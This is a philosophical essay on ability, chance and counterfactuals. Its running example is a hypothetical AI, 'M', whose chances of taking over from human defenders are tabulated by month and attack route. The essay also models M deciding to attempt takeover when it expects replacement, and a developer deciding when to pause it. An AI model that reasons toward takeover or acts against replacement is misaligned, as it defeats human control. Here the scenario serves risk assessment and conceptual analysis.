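In Fusco's formal version, an agent can bring about an outcome if there is a way history could go on from here in which the agent's powers ensure that outcome. Fusco illustrates this with a very wide dartboard made of thin numbered tiles. A player who aims at tile *i* hits some tile *j* that is at most δ tiles away, where δ is her margin of error. For a set of tiles K, this gives:

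The player can hit K if and only if there is some *i* such that every *j* with |*i* − *j*| ≤ δ is in K.

Suppose δ is 2. The player can hit a composite number (one that is the product of smaller whole numbers) by aiming at 50, because 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 are all composite. She can't hit a prime, because no five neighbouring numbers are all prime. If she aims at 47 and hits it, she does so by luck, not through an ability to hit primes. Similarly, M's margin of error in May covers both routes, so M can't take over, whether or not it would get lucky.

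Requiring an ability to guarantee success rules out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives hitting a Major League fastball as an example of a rare and notable ability, and even excellent batters get a hit in only about three of every ten official at-bats. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023) describes abilities as coming in degrees of fallibility and often not being "sure-fire". A defender of the requirement could ignore very unlikely failures, but would then have to say how unlikely a failure must be to be ignored.

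That amounts to setting a threshold, which some philosophers do openly. On Jaster's view, an agent has an ability if it succeeds "across a sufficient proportion of modal space", meaning in enough of the relevant possible situations. Jaster also wants a theory of ability to explain why abilities come in degrees and why claims about them depend on context, and a proportion is well suited to explaining both. Weighted by likelihood, M succeeds in 36% of the situations in which it makes an attempt in May, so whether it is able to take over depends on whether 36% is enough.

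In *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, Willer suggests that ordinary speakers consider someone skilled at a task if they think the person has "a good chance at succeeding" when trying. Willer offers this as an account of how people judge skill, not as the meaning of "can", though Mandelkern treats it as a threshold view. For Willer, an agent can do something if the action is available, which requires enough understanding of how to bring the result about. For example, people can easily pick a raffle ticket but can't just pick a winning one.

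A less direct approach treats control as a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted both in making a claim and in denying it. According to Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, someone who says that Ava is able to hit the bullseye asserts only that a hit is possible. But the speaker also presupposes, roughly, that if Ava does hit it, some state she is in is enough to cause the hit in suitable background conditions. An expert's intention to throw is enough if nobody pushes her and the wind stays calm, but a beginner's isn't, because the dart's path also depends on chance. So for Susie, a beginner, it is neither true that she is able to hit the bullseye nor true that she is unable to.

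Santorio's evidence includes a fair lottery in which Ava has a ticket. Both "Ava is able to win" and "Ava is unable to win" sound wrong. Santorio prefers to talk about causes rather than an agent's control because we also say that steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons.

M's decision to attempt a takeover in May isn't enough to cause one, so on this view we should neither affirm nor deny that M is able to take over. But this depends on what counts as background, because M's decision is enough if we include the defenders' slowness and M's lucky guess. In *Santorio on being neither able nor unable*, Schwarz makes a similar complaint about a later version of the theory. He argues that unless something limits the background, a person could count as able to jump over the moon in a conversation where the speakers assume that the person does so.

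### Mandelkern's argument from chances

Mandelkern argues against all three approaches by asking how *likely* it is that someone is able to do something. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws, purely by luck, and will throw at 3 pm. It seems obvious that the chance she will be able to hit the bullseye then is 0.1%.

The question about Susie doesn't sound confused, and 0.1% is a sensible answer. If ability required a guarantee or a good chance of success, the answer should be zero, because we already know that Susie has neither. If control were a presupposition, the question should sound confused. Mandelkern compares it to asking how likely Liam is to miss *another* rent payment when he has never missed one. Defenders of Control can't solve the problem by setting a lower threshold, because Mandelkern can always change the example to make Susie a worse player.

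Perhaps people who answer 0.1% are thinking about whether Susie *will* hit the bullseye. Mandelkern tests this by making it uncertain whether she will throw. If there is a 50% chance that she throws, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it stays at 0.1%. Likewise, the chance that Ginger can make a free throw stays at 10% however unlikely she is to play.

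Mandelkern thinks the 10% figure still holds when we know that Ginger stayed on the bench, though he finds this judgment less clear. In English, "was able to" often implies that she made the shot. Hindi and French have past-tense verb forms without that implication, and the speakers he consulted gave the same answers in those languages.

These judgments also support Success. If succeeding implies being able, the chance that someone is able to do something must be at least as high as the chance that they try and succeed, as it is in all of Mandelkern's examples.

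They also suggest a different account of Kenny's card example. Suppose Alice will draw one card at random from a shuffled pack. Kenny thought it false that she can draw a red card and false that she can draw a black one. Mandelkern gives each claim a 50% chance of being true. We don't know which is true, so we shouldn't assert either, but that doesn't make both false.

These examples fit Mandelkern's formula, on which the chance that someone can do something equals the chance that they do it if they try. The formula has exceptions, such as the lift with crossed wires, David's breathing, and the lottery and autopilot cases when the options are divided finely. It also doesn't apply where nobody could be trying, as when we say that a black hole is able to absorb a galaxy. It does apply to an overloaded lift, because someone can try loading it. If the lift has a 70% chance of carrying three thousand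 pounds, there is a 70% chance that it is able to carry that weight.

With M's options described in the simplest way, the formula gives a 0.36 chance that M could take over in May. This doesn't mean that M has about a third of an ability. It means that "M could take over in May" is either true or false for all we know, and that we should be 36% confident that it is true. (The formula therefore conflicts with the view that an attempt must succeed in *all* the closest worlds, which would make the claim false whenever failure was a real possibility.)

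On Mandelkern's account, the claim can be true without success reaching any particular probability, but we can assert it only if success is probable enough. He thinks we can't say that Alice can draw a red card because 50% isn't probable enough in ordinary circumstances, but he doesn't say what would be. The same problem affects denials. If a developer wrote in a safety report that M could not take over, and M's chance of success was 2%, the statement would have a 2% chance of being false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people will use the report.

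Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, proposes a much simpler link between ability and chance: something can happen if and only if its chance is above zero. Eagle's reason is that it sounds plainly false to say that a coin can't land heads when tossed but has some chance of doing so, though Eagle admits that the principle is "somewhat naive". On this principle, if M has a 2% chance of taking over, it is certain that M could, whereas Mandelkern's formula makes it only 2% likely that M could. The principle is plausible for coins, which Eagle has in mind as much as people. For AI, however, it would imply that the random text generator could take over, since its chance of producing a successful plan is also above zero.

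### A weaker and a stronger "can"

Schwarz thinks that "can" is ambiguous, and that only one of its readings requires control. In his 2021 blog post *Ability, control, and chance*, he imagines Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of pi. On the weaker reading, an agent can do something if some action available to them would amount to doing it. Cyril can therefore recite the digits, because he can say "three", "one", "four" and so on. The stronger reading also requires control, in the form of knowing which action that is, so in this sense Cyril can't recite them. Schwarz objects that Fusco and others require control even on the weaker reading, and says he has found few arguments for doing so.

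Schwarz's example of a safe illustrates the stronger reading of "able". Maisy doesn't know the combination and has little time to experiment. If someone urgently asks whether anyone is able to open the safe, she can truthfully say, "Sorry, I'm not." But she is capable of turning the dial to the right numbers, so in the weaker sense she is able to open it.

Maisy's answer is a problem for Mandelkern, who denies that "able" has any reading on which we are sure that an agent can't do something merely because she lacks control over it. Maisy seems sure that she isn't able to open the safe, even though she might guess the combination by luck. Mandelkern could reply that she is ignoring a tiny chance. If the safe had only two possible combinations and Maisy had time to try one, "Sorry, I'm not" would be odd and "maybe" would be more natural, though she still wouldn't know the combination. This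 suggests that her chance of success matters as well as her knowledge. With two routes to choose from in May, M is much more like Maisy with the two-combination safe than Maisy with the original one.

Schwarz himself has doubts about the weaker reading. "Oddly, the probabilities seem to matter," he writes. He accepts that on this reading he can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, since he would only have to move the pieces in the right way. He is less sure that a computer program that prints random symbols can translate *War and Peace*. Quantum mechanics gives anyone who jumps a minute chance of rising 30 metres, but hardly anyone would say that people can do so. There is also a minute chance that a healthy person who tries to jump won't leave the ground, but we still say that she can jump 10 centimetres.

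One possible repair is to ignore worlds that contain quasi-miracles, Lewis's term for remarkable events with a very low probability. Schwarz isn't convinced, because a dart that lands at random is no less likely to hit the bullseye than any other spot of the same size. The repair would at least exclude the random text generator. But a 2% chance is far too high to count as a quasi-miracle, so the repair wouldn't help us decide what to say about an AI like M.

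### M's chances over a year

Earlier, M had no access to either route in January. Suppose now that it has a little access from the start, and that its skills and access grow during the year. By July it has a good idea which route is open, and by September it knows. Its chance of success in an attempt made in each month is as follows, with the verdicts that different standards give on whether it could take over:

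| Month | Chance of success | Above zero | At least 10% | At least 50% | At least 90% | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.02 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| March | 0.12 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| May | 0.36 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| July | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| September | 0.92 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Among the months listed, M is first able to take over in March if the threshold is 10%, in July if it is 50%, and in September if it is 90%. If ability requires guaranteed success, M is never able to take over, and wouldn't be even if its chance rose to 0.999. Three people using the three percentage thresholds could agree about M's skills, access and defenders in every month and still disagree by up to six months about when it became able to take over. Under Mandelkern's formula, the claim that M can take over grows more probable over time,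 and there is no first month in which it becomes true.

Being able to wait until September doesn't mean that M could already take over in January. Kenny considered a similar argument about languages. If an interviewer asked whether he could speak German, he could hardly answer yes on the grounds that three years of courses would give him the ability.

Schwarz's stronger reading picks out a date, the point between July and September when M learns which route is open. But M could know what to do and still be unlikely to succeed. If the defenders were more alert, M might have only a 5% chance of getting through the open route.

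### What could select a threshold

How often someone must succeed before we say they can do something varies by task. A batter who gets a hit three times in ten can hit Major League pitching, but nobody would say that a surgeon can remove an appendix if only three in ten of her patients survive. The standard seems to depend on how well others do and how bad a failure would be. Nobody has a record of other takeover attempts to compare with M's.

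A 50% chance of success is a natural point at which to switch from predicting failure to predicting success, because above it success is more likely. But it isn't obvious why ability should begin there. M's chance could rise from 49% to 51% just because the defenders became slightly slower, without M gaining any new skill or access.

If M's chance of success jumped suddenly, people could leave the threshold vague and still agree on when M became able to take over. Suppose someone gave M a master password one night and its chance of success rose from 2% to 92%. Thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% would then all give the same date. Whether a real system's chances would jump like this is an empirical question about the system and its defences.

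When the rise is gradual, a practical purpose can still select a threshold. Suppose the developer can pause M for a month, which removes the risk of takeover for that month. Pausing is worth its cost if:

chance that M tries × chance of success if it tries × loss from a takeover > cost of pausing

Dividing both sides by the chance that M tries and the loss gives the chance of success above which the developer should pause M:

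threshold = cost of pausing ÷ (chance that M tries × loss from a takeover)

If pausing costs 1 unit, the threshold varies as follows:

| Loss from a takeover | Chance that M tries | Threshold | First listed month in which to pause M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | 50% | July |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10% | March |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | January |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | None |

The numbers are artificial, and many people would say that 10,000 is far too low for something as bad as the loss of human control. A larger loss lowers the threshold, so someone who takes the stakes seriously should worry even when an AI's chance of success is too low to ordinarily count as an ability to take over.

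But these are thresholds for pausing M, and they are probably not thresholds for ability. The second and fourth rows of the table describe systems with the same chances of success that differ only in how likely they are to try. If the practical threshold determined what an AI could do, the more willing system would be able to take over in March, while the less willing one would still be unable to in September. That would remove the distinction between being unable and being unwilling, which the takeover claim is meant to draw.

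A purpose can therefore justify setting a probability threshold for the word "could", but that threshold doesn't mark a boundary in the AI itself. Someone who knows the probabilities can make the decision without the word. Anyone else needs to know which threshold the speaker is using, since "M could not take over" might mean that M's chance of success is below 1% or only that it is below 50%.

M's own threshold for trying may differ from the developer's. Suppose M values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and carrying on as it is at *s*. If it maximises expected value, it will try when its chance of success is greater than *s*. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon might have an *s* of 0.05, and would try in March, when its chance is 0.12. A system with an *s* of 0.95 wouldn't try even in September. A developer who used the 50% threshold would report in March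 that neither system could take over, although the first already had reason to try.

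## Whether there is a fact about an attempt never made

Suppose M never tries to take over, and the developer deletes it at the end of September. Its chance of success would have been 0.36 if it had tried in May and 0.92 if it had tried in September. Is there also a fact about whether M *would* have succeeded if it had tried?

The conditional analysis and the act conditional analysis both define what M could have done by what would have happened if it had tried something. If there is no fact about what would have happened, neither analysis can settle whether M could have taken over.

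### A man who never met danger

Michael Dummett (1959), in *Truth*, discusses a similar question, whether a man called Jones, now dead, was brave if he never faced danger. Calling him brave means, roughly, that he would have acted bravely if he had faced danger. Dummett thought we might learn as much as we liked about Jones's life and still have no grounds for saying whether he would have.

Dummett thought that if Jones was brave, this had to be because of the sort of fact we normally treat as evidence of bravery. If there are no such facts, we can't fill the gap with a hidden fact of some other kind. He therefore disagreed with people who would insist that Jones must have been either brave or not brave, even if only God could know which.

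Most counterfactuals about ordinary objects raise this problem less sharply. If a dry match would have lit when struck, ordinary facts about the match and the room explain why. Dummett later called a statement "barely true" if it is true and nothing further makes it true. A counterfactual could be barely true only if two worlds could have the same laws and match in everything that ever happens, yet differ in what would have happened. Jones's brain, upbringing and behaviour would be exactly the same in both worlds, but in one he would have stood his ground and in the other he would have run away.

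M is partly like the match. Its weights, its access and the defenders' working hours are facts about the actual world, and they explain why its chance of success in May was 0.36 rather than 0.01. But they don't determine whether M would have blundered or which of the two routes it would have picked, so they don't support the claim that it would definitely have succeeded in May, or that it would definitely have failed.

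### A coin that nobody tosses

Philosophers often discuss the problem by asking whether a fair coin that nobody tossed would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. They assume that a toss is chancy, meaning that the laws of nature and the state of the world beforehand don't settle how the coin lands.

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, quotes two stories by Robert Stalnaker about Tweedledee and Tweedledum. In one, they toss a coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is certain it landed heads, and Tweedledum is certain it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the other, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it *would* have landed. This time we feel little inclination to say that one of them must be right.

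Lewis would say that they are both wrong. On his theory, "it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all of the closest worlds where someone tosses it, and the same goes for tails. The coin lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others, so both claims are false.

Stalnaker's own theory evaluates a conditional at a single closest world. When several worlds are equally close, we may choose any of them. The conditional is true if it is true whichever world we choose, false if it is false whichever we choose, and otherwise indeterminate. "It would have landed heads" is therefore indeterminate. But the coin lands heads or tails in every world we could choose, so "It would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true.

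A third view is that one of the two claims is true. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, argues that there are facts about what would have happened, which he calls counterfacts. He thinks they are part of the basic structure of reality and that what actually happens does not determine them. On his view, Tweedledee and Tweedledum are unreasonable to be so certain, but one of them is right. He compares them to two people arguing about whether they are brains in a vat. No observation could settle that argument, but almost everyone thinks that one side would be correct.

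On Stefánsson's account, a complete description of reality specifies which world is actual and also, for every supposition, which world would have been actual if the supposition had been true. Two such descriptions could fit M in May. In both, M never tries to take over, and every log entry and every particle is the same. But one pairs these events with a world in which M tries and succeeds, and the other pairs them with a world in which M tries and fails. Being 36% confident that M would have succeeded means being 36% confident that the pairing with success is correct.

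The three views give these verdicts on M in May:

| View | "M would have succeeded" | "M would have failed" | "M would have succeeded or M would have failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | False | False |
| Stalnaker | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | True |
| Primitive facts | True or false, but we can't tell which | The opposite | True |

The first two rows would be the same for September. On Lewis's view, a 0.08 chance of failure is enough to make it false that M would have succeeded.

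Lewis's verdicts assume that the worlds where M succeeds and the worlds where it fails are equally close. Hájek challenges this assumption with an example. A chancy coin controls a doomsday machine, which destroys the world if the coin lands tails and does nothing if it lands heads. Nobody tosses the coin. A world that survives is more like ours than a ruined one, so a theory based on similarity seems to imply that the coin would have landed heads. That can't be right, because the toss is chancy. The example adds chance to Fine's objection about Nixon and the button, which Lewis answered by giving approximate similarity "little or no" weight. Hájek points out that even a little weight would break the tie. It would make "M would have failed" true, and it would do the same for a system with a 0.999 chance of success. Lewis's theory therefore gives sensible verdicts about takeover only if approximate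 similarity has no weight.

Primitive facts have a different drawback. In *Contra counterfactism*, Hájek rejects them while granting the view some virtues, and in the earlier work he argues that any further fact steering the coin towards heads would mean that the toss wasn't chancy. A supporter of the view can reply that the fact doesn't steer anything and is only about how a chancy toss would have come out. But Stefánsson accepts that there must then be a fact about exactly how his partner would have dropped a plate that she put safely in the cupboard. Likewise, there would be a fact about the minute M would have attacked, the route it would have picked and every word it would have written. Even if such facts exist, the developer couldn't discover them by examining M, and they wouldn't change anything M or the defenders actually did.

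### Conditional excluded middle

The last column of the table is about conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if A, then B" or "if A, then not B" is true. Stalnaker and Stefánsson accept it, and Lewis and Hájek reject it. All four can accept that either M would have succeeded or it is *not the case* that M would have succeeded, which is easy to confuse with conditional excluded middle. Lewis thinks it is not the case that M would have succeeded, but he doesn't conclude that M would have failed.

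Denying the principle can sound strange. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Under Lewis's theory, it is false that they would both have been French, and also false that they would not both have been French. According to Stefánsson, Lewis admitted that this sounds like a contradiction.

Stefánsson also mentions inferences with words such as "none" and "every". Suppose that none of five AI systems ever tried to take over, but that each would have had a 0.9 chance of success. "None of them would have succeeded if it had tried" seems to mean the same as "Every one of them would have failed if it had tried". On Lewis's view, the first sentence is true, because it is false of each system that it would have succeeded, but the second is false. A developer could therefore truthfully put the first sentence in a safety report about five extremely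 dangerous systems.

The best argument for the principle, though, comes from how likely people think each outcome is. Someone who accepts the figures will say it is 36% likely that M would have succeeded in May and 64% likely that M would have failed. These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the possibility that neither claim is true. On Lewis's view, both answers should be zero. Mandelkern's judgment that Ginger, who stayed on the bench, still had a 10% chance of being able to make a free throw fits the same pattern.

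The main argument against the principle relies on the word "might". If M had tried in May, it might have failed. That seems to rule out saying that it would have succeeded, because "it might have failed, but it would have succeeded" sounds contradictory. M might also have succeeded, which rules out saying that it would have failed. So neither claim is true. Hájek uses the same argument against Stalnaker. If "the coin might land tails" is definitely true and incompatible with "the coin would land heads", then the second claim is false, not merely indeterminate.

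Stalnaker and the philosopher Keith DeRose reply that "might" here is about what we know. "M might have failed" means that, for all we know, M would have failed. This can be true even if M would have succeeded, but nobody could sensibly assert both, because they would be claiming to know something while admitting that they don't. Stefánsson accepts conditional excluded middle but isn't satisfied with this reply. He says that if a dropped plate might have flown off sideways because of a rare quantum event, this is a real physical possibility and not just a gap in our knowledge. The same seems true of M's blunders.

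Neither argument is decisive. The figures of 36% and 64% are hard to give up, but they don't prove that there is a hidden truth to be 36% confident in. They are also a problem for Stalnaker, because it is odd to be 36% confident that a claim is true while being sure that it is indeterminate. Dorothy Edgington offers another explanation. In a passage that Hájek (2014) quotes, she says that how confident we are in a conditional depends on how probable the second part is, supposing the first is true. On her view, conditionals don't have truth values the way ordinary statements do. The 36% would then measure how likely success was given an attempt, and nobody would need to say what makes "M would have succeeded" true.

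### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek thinks that chance makes almost everything we say about what would have happened false. Even if a coin has only a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails, it is false that it would land heads if tossed. On common interpretations of quantum mechanics, something bizarre has a tiny chance of happening in nearly any situation. There is a minute chance that someone who jumps won't come down, so Hájek counts "if I jumped, I would come down" as false too.

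The obvious reply is that an outcome would happen if its chance was high enough. Hájek's answer to this is the best part of his argument:

1. Suppose that a chance of 0.999999 is high enough, and consider a coin with that chance of landing heads.
2. If someone tossed it 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, because its chance of doing so is high enough. So would the second, the third and all the others.
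3. If each toss would land heads, then all of them would.
4. But the chance that they all land heads is 0.999999^100,000,000, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The chance of at least one tail is therefore more than high enough, so at least one toss would land tails.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Requiring a higher chance doesn't help, because Hájek can always choose a more biased coin and more tosses. We have to give up either the idea that a high chance is enough to make a "would" claim true or the principle used in step 3, that if B would have happened and C would have happened, then both would have happened. Philosophers call this principle agglomeration, and Hájek keeps it.

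Leitgeb (2012) develops the opposite approach, on which a counterfactual can be true despite some exceptions, as long as they aren't too widespread. Suppose a takeover attempt needs twenty independent steps, each with a 0.95 chance of going right, and that a chance of 0.9 is high enough for "would". Then it is true of each step that it would have gone right, but the chance that all twenty go right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Anyone who goes through the plan one step at a time, agreeing that each would have worked, will conclude that the attempt would have succeeded, when it would probably have failed. A theory that accepts high chance as enough has to rule out this reasoning, and perhaps it should, since the reasoning is bad. But then we can no longer freely combine claims about what would have happened.

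Other philosophers say that the truth of "if I jumped, I would come down" depends on context. In ordinary conversation we ignore the possibility that someone who jumps won't come down, so the sentence is true. Once somebody mentions quantum mechanics, we stop ignoring that possibility and the sentence becomes false. Hájek compares this with saying "All the beer is in the fridge" at a party. If the conversation later turns to all the beer in the world, the speaker can still insist that they were right, because they only meant the beer for the party. Hájek thinks we can't defend the claim about jumping this way. When we learn about the chance of not coming down, we feel that we were wrong before, because the chance was there all along. Similarly, if a friend is standing by with some chance of catching anyone who jumps, it isn't true that a jumper would hit the ground, whether or not anyone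 has noticed the friend.

This seems right about the friend but less convincing about quantum events. People who say that a plate would have fallen if dropped probably don't mean to rule out every remote physical possibility that it wouldn't. But the dispute makes little difference to M, because a 0.64 chance of failure is too large to ignore in a discussion of takeover, and so is September's 0.08.

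The question does matter for how people describe far stronger systems. The first step of Carlsmith's argument is that some AI would succeed if it chose to try. On Hájek's view, that is false even of a superintelligence with a 0.999999 chance of success. It is also false that a very weak system would fail if it tried, as long as it has any chance of success. Hájek allows that many false counterfactuals are still reasonable to assert. He also accepts many that include a word such as "probably", so "it would almost certainly succeed" can be true. Carlsmith's argument works just as well with that wording, because a near-certain chance of success is enough to make people depend on the AI's motives.

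### David at Keilah

Theologians were arguing about the same problem in the sixteenth century, as Adams explains in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977). In the First Book of Samuel, David is staying in Keilah, a city he has just rescued, when he hears that King Saul is planning to attack. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the people of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both. David leaves, so Saul never besieges the city and the people never have the chance to betray him.

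Jesuit theologians treated this story as evidence that God knows what people *would* freely do in situations that never arise. They called this middle knowledge because they placed it between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and God's knowledge of what is actual. They used it to explain how God could control history without making people unfree by causing their choices. God could arrange the circumstances in which people would freely do what his plan required. The Jesuits' Dominican opponents seem to have thought that God controls history by causing human actions.

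Adams asks what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed, and goes through the candidates:

- An actual siege can't make it true, because there never was one.
- Logic can't, because David could stay without Saul attacking.
- Earlier causes can't, because Saul's choice would then not have been free in the sense the Jesuits required.
- Saul's character and intentions can't, because a free person may act out of character or change their mind.

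Adams had made the objection more briefly in *Middle Knowledge* (1973), where he also ruled out a plan by God to make Saul attack, since that too would take away Saul's freedom. Saul's character does support the claim that he would *probably* have besieged the city. Adams remarks that this is enough for David to act on, if he is prudent, but not for the Jesuits, who thought God knows what definitely would have happened.

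The Jesuit Luis de Molina answered that God's mind is so perfect that it can know with certainty what is uncertain in itself. His fellow Jesuit Francisco Suárez saw that this doesn't work, because even a perfect mind can't know more about something than there is to know. Suárez proposed instead that every possible person has the property of being someone who would, or would not, freely do a given thing in a given situation, and that nothing else gives them this property. Adams finds this proposal hard to refute, but says he has no idea what such a property would be.

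Suárez's property is very close to Stefánsson's primitive facts, and *Contra counterfactism* traces the modern view back to Molina's followers. Suárez also accepted conditional excluded middle. He thought "Saul would besiege the city" and "Saul would not besiege the city" contradict each other, so one of them must be true. His Dominican opponent Diego Alvarez replied that to contradict a conditional we must deny all of it, not just its second half. Lewis would make the same reply about M.

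Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, argues that Adams hasn't shown that these conditionals can't be true. As part of his defence, he argues that if God can know what people will freely do, although nothing yet makes it true, then middle knowledge is no more problematic than foreknowledge. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, rejects this comparison because the two kinds of knowledge differ in important ways. One difference is that a claim about a siege that never happens has no later event to match it, as a true prediction does.

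Adams's list applies to M with few changes. No takeover ever happened, and M's trying doesn't logically guarantee success. If the outcome was chancy, earlier causes didn't guarantee it either. M's skills and access support only the claim that it would have had a 0.36 chance of success. The defenders are people, and their responses might be free in the sense the Jesuits had in mind. Someone who believes in that kind of freedom should think the defenders' part in the outcome was undetermined, even if M itself was deterministic.

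David's position was similar to a developer's, because he had to decide whether to stay before finding out what would happen if he did. Adams calls conditionals used to make such decisions deliberative, and points out that people who rely on them assume that their truth doesn't depend on what they decide. A developer deciding whether to keep M running for another month needs something that doesn't depend on that decision. M's chance of success is a good candidate, and like David, a prudent developer can act on it.

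### Chance and the many ways of trying

Chance is one reason there may be no fact about whether M would have succeeded. The other is that "if M had tried" doesn't specify how. M might have attacked at night or during the day, by the left route or the right one, and these attempts could have turned out differently.

Hájek illustrates this with a thin glass that has one small tough spot on its base. The glass survives a blow to that spot but breaks if struck anywhere else. Hájek denies that it would break if struck, because it might be struck on the tough spot. The problem arises because "if struck" covers many different blows, even though no chance is involved once we know where the blow lands.

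Hájek supports this with the principle that a conditional listing several possibilities is false if it fails for any one of them. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" seems false because of Baghdad, and adding Naples, Venice and Florence to the list doesn't change that. He then treats "if I jumped" as short for a very long list of exact ways of jumping. Since I would not come down in at least one of them, it is false that I would come down if I jumped.

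That last step is open to dispute, because the same reasoning would make "if someone had struck this match, it would have lit" false, since somebody might have struck it underwater. Most people would reply that this possibility is too far-fetched to count. But M's case doesn't depend on far-fetched possibilities. Suppose the left route was the open one. M didn't know this, so trying the right route was just as natural as trying the left, and a claim about what would have happened if M had tried has to cover both.

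The problem remains even if determinism is true. Each attempt, specified down to the last particle, would then have only one possible outcome, but "M tries in May" fits a huge number of exact attempts, some of which would succeed and others fail. Hájek makes the same point about the air in a room. Even under deterministic physics, a few of the possible starting positions of its molecules lead to all the air rushing into one corner, and "if I were in the room" doesn't rule them out.

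The randomness in an AI model's output usually comes from numbers that the computer calculates by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed and inputs, the model will produce the same output, or very nearly. An engineer could therefore remove most of the chance from M's own behaviour by fixing the seed. But there would still be no fact about which seed M *would* have used in an attempt it never made, or which document would have prompted it to try.

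Choosing the attempt that differs least from what actually happened may still leave us with several equally close ways of trying. The usual rule does exclude many possibilities, because it keeps history the same until shortly before the attempt. It would also be a mistake to rely on closeness alone. Hájek considers the claim that if he were *at least* seven feet tall, he would be *exactly* seven feet tall. A simple similarity theory seems to make this absurd claim true, because any extra height would take him further from his actual height. Similarly, the attempt that differed least from M's actual behaviour might be the feeblest one that still counted as trying, and we would learn little about M from its failure.

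### The chance of success for a specified attempt

The views that disagree about whether M would have succeeded mostly agree about its chances once we say what M would have done. Suppose that defenders are too slow with a probability of 0.95 at night and 0.65 during the day, which averages out at the usual 0.8. M carries out its own part correctly with a probability of 0.9, as before:

| Attempt in May | Chance of success |
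|---|---|
| Open route, at night | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Open route, during the day | 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 |
| Closed route, at any time | 0 |

Lewis can accept the claim that if M had tried the open route at night, its chance of success would have been 0.855, because M has that chance in all the closest worlds where it makes such an attempt. Stalnaker can accept it for the same reason, whichever of those worlds we choose. Stefánsson can accept it too, but adds that there is also a fact about how the attempt would have turned out. Even Hájek allows that the circumstances of a toss that never happens can fix the chance of heads, but not the result. Adams's objection doesn't apply, because M's skills and the defenders' working hours provide a basis for the claim.

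We only need to specify the attempt closely enough for our purpose, and no view requires us to describe every particle before we can say anything useful. M's chance might still vary slightly from one minute of the night to the next, in which case "between 0.8 and 0.9" would be safer than 0.855.

The overall figure of 0.36 is less secure, because it also depends on how likely each kind of attempt was. It assumes that M was equally likely to pick either route and to attack by day or by night. If M would certainly have attacked at night, the figure rises to 0.5 × 0.855, or about 0.43. M's weights might determine these probabilities, for instance by making a night attack very likely. If they don't, the assessor has to choose the probabilities, and two careful assessors could choose different ones without either being wrong about M.

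Determinism makes it harder to say what these chances are. Many philosophers think that if the exact state of the world settles every outcome, the only real chances are 0 and 1, and figures in between merely reflect our ignorance. Eagle argues that a deterministic theory such as classical physics can still allow chances between 0 and 1. Even if he is wrong, 0.855 can describe the share of the exact ways of attacking at night through the open route that would have worked, provided we can agree on how to weight them. That share depends on M's skills and on the defences, and the developer could have lowered it by putting more people on the night shift.

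## What can be said before the event and what in hindsight

If M tries to take over, people will find out how the attempt went. They may then also seem to know whether M could have taken over, which nobody could say for certain beforehand.

People talk this way about smaller feats. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan imagines a terrible darts player about to throw. "I can hit the bullseye on this throw" would be a strong claim for this player, and a slim chance of a lucky hit isn't enough to support it. But if the dart does land in the bullseye, everyone has to admit that the player was able to hit it on that throw, even though the player is no better at darts than before.

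### Boylan's puzzle

Boylan starts from three observations:

- If someone did a thing, they were able to do it on that occasion.
- If someone can't do a thing, they won't do it. "I can't hit the bullseye on this throw, but I will" sounds absurd, and so does "but I might".
- Someone can be certain to do one thing or another without its being true that they can do the one or that they can do the other.

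The last observation comes from an example similar to Kenny's card player. An unreliable darts player never misses the board, but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and the top half when aiming for the bottom. The next dart will land in one half or the other, yet it doesn't seem true that the player can hit the top half on this throw, or that the player can hit the bottom half. This is harder to deny if the board is divided into a million numbered regions. The dart will land in one of them, so if doing a thing always implied being able to do it, there would be some particular region that the player can hit on this throw, which is not believable.

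It is hard to accept all three observations at once. The unreliable player seems to show that doing something doesn't imply being able to do it. But if "can't" implies "won't", then by ordinary logic "will" implies "can". And if the player hit the top half on Monday without being able to, it should be acceptable to say so on Tuesday, but it isn't. Mandelkern accepts that success implies ability and treats the player's claims as uncertain, not untrue. Boylan rejects the implication and tries to explain why it seems so convincing.

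### What an action settles

The explanation depends on allowing claims about ability to be indeterminate. Suppose that "the dart will hit the top half" is true and "the player can hit the top half" is indeterminate. Then we can't infer the second claim from the first, because the first is true and the second isn't. But we can still infer "won't" from "can't", because "can't" is true only when "can" is definitely false.

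Boylan builds the theory in four steps:

1. Take all the possible worlds that match ours up to now and differ only afterwards. Together they form what Boylan calls an unsettled world. Before the toss of a fair coin, for example, it includes worlds where the coin lands heads and worlds where it lands tails.
2. Call a claim true if it is true in all of these worlds, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise indeterminate.
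3. List the actions available to the agent, which are usually things the agent could try. The agent will do exactly one of them.
4. For each action, look only at the worlds where the agent does it, and check whether the agent gets the result in all of them, some of them or none.

An agent can do a thing if at least one available action leads to it in all the relevant worlds. It is false that the agent can do it if every available action leads to it in none of them. In all other cases the claim is indeterminate. Three darts players illustrate the possibilities:

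| Player | Available throws | "I can hit the bullseye on this throw" |
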